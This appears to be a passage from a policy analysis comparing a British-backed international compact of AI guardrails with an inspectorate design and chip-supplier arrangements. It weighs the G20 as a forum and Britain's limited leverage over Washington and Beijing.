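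The compact most resembles the first half of the inspectorate design, with common standards and outside checks but no control over chips. The published guardrails include no compute threshold, no ranking of countries and no penalty for a government that ignores them. Britain is offering other countries the institute's expertise, and the institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. Governments would give up little by accepting these standards, and a later agency could certify compliance with them. The first guardrail will be the hardest to turn into a standard, because the institute doubts that existing methods can meet it.

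The G20 is a better forum for this than a club of chip suppliers. The United States and China are both members, and so are India, Brazil, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, which BIS had put in the middle tier. Taiwan is not a member, so a later agreement on chips would have to include it some other way. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead but needs the support of Washington and Beijing. Britain has few ways to press either, because it controls nothing they need as badly as other countries need American chips.
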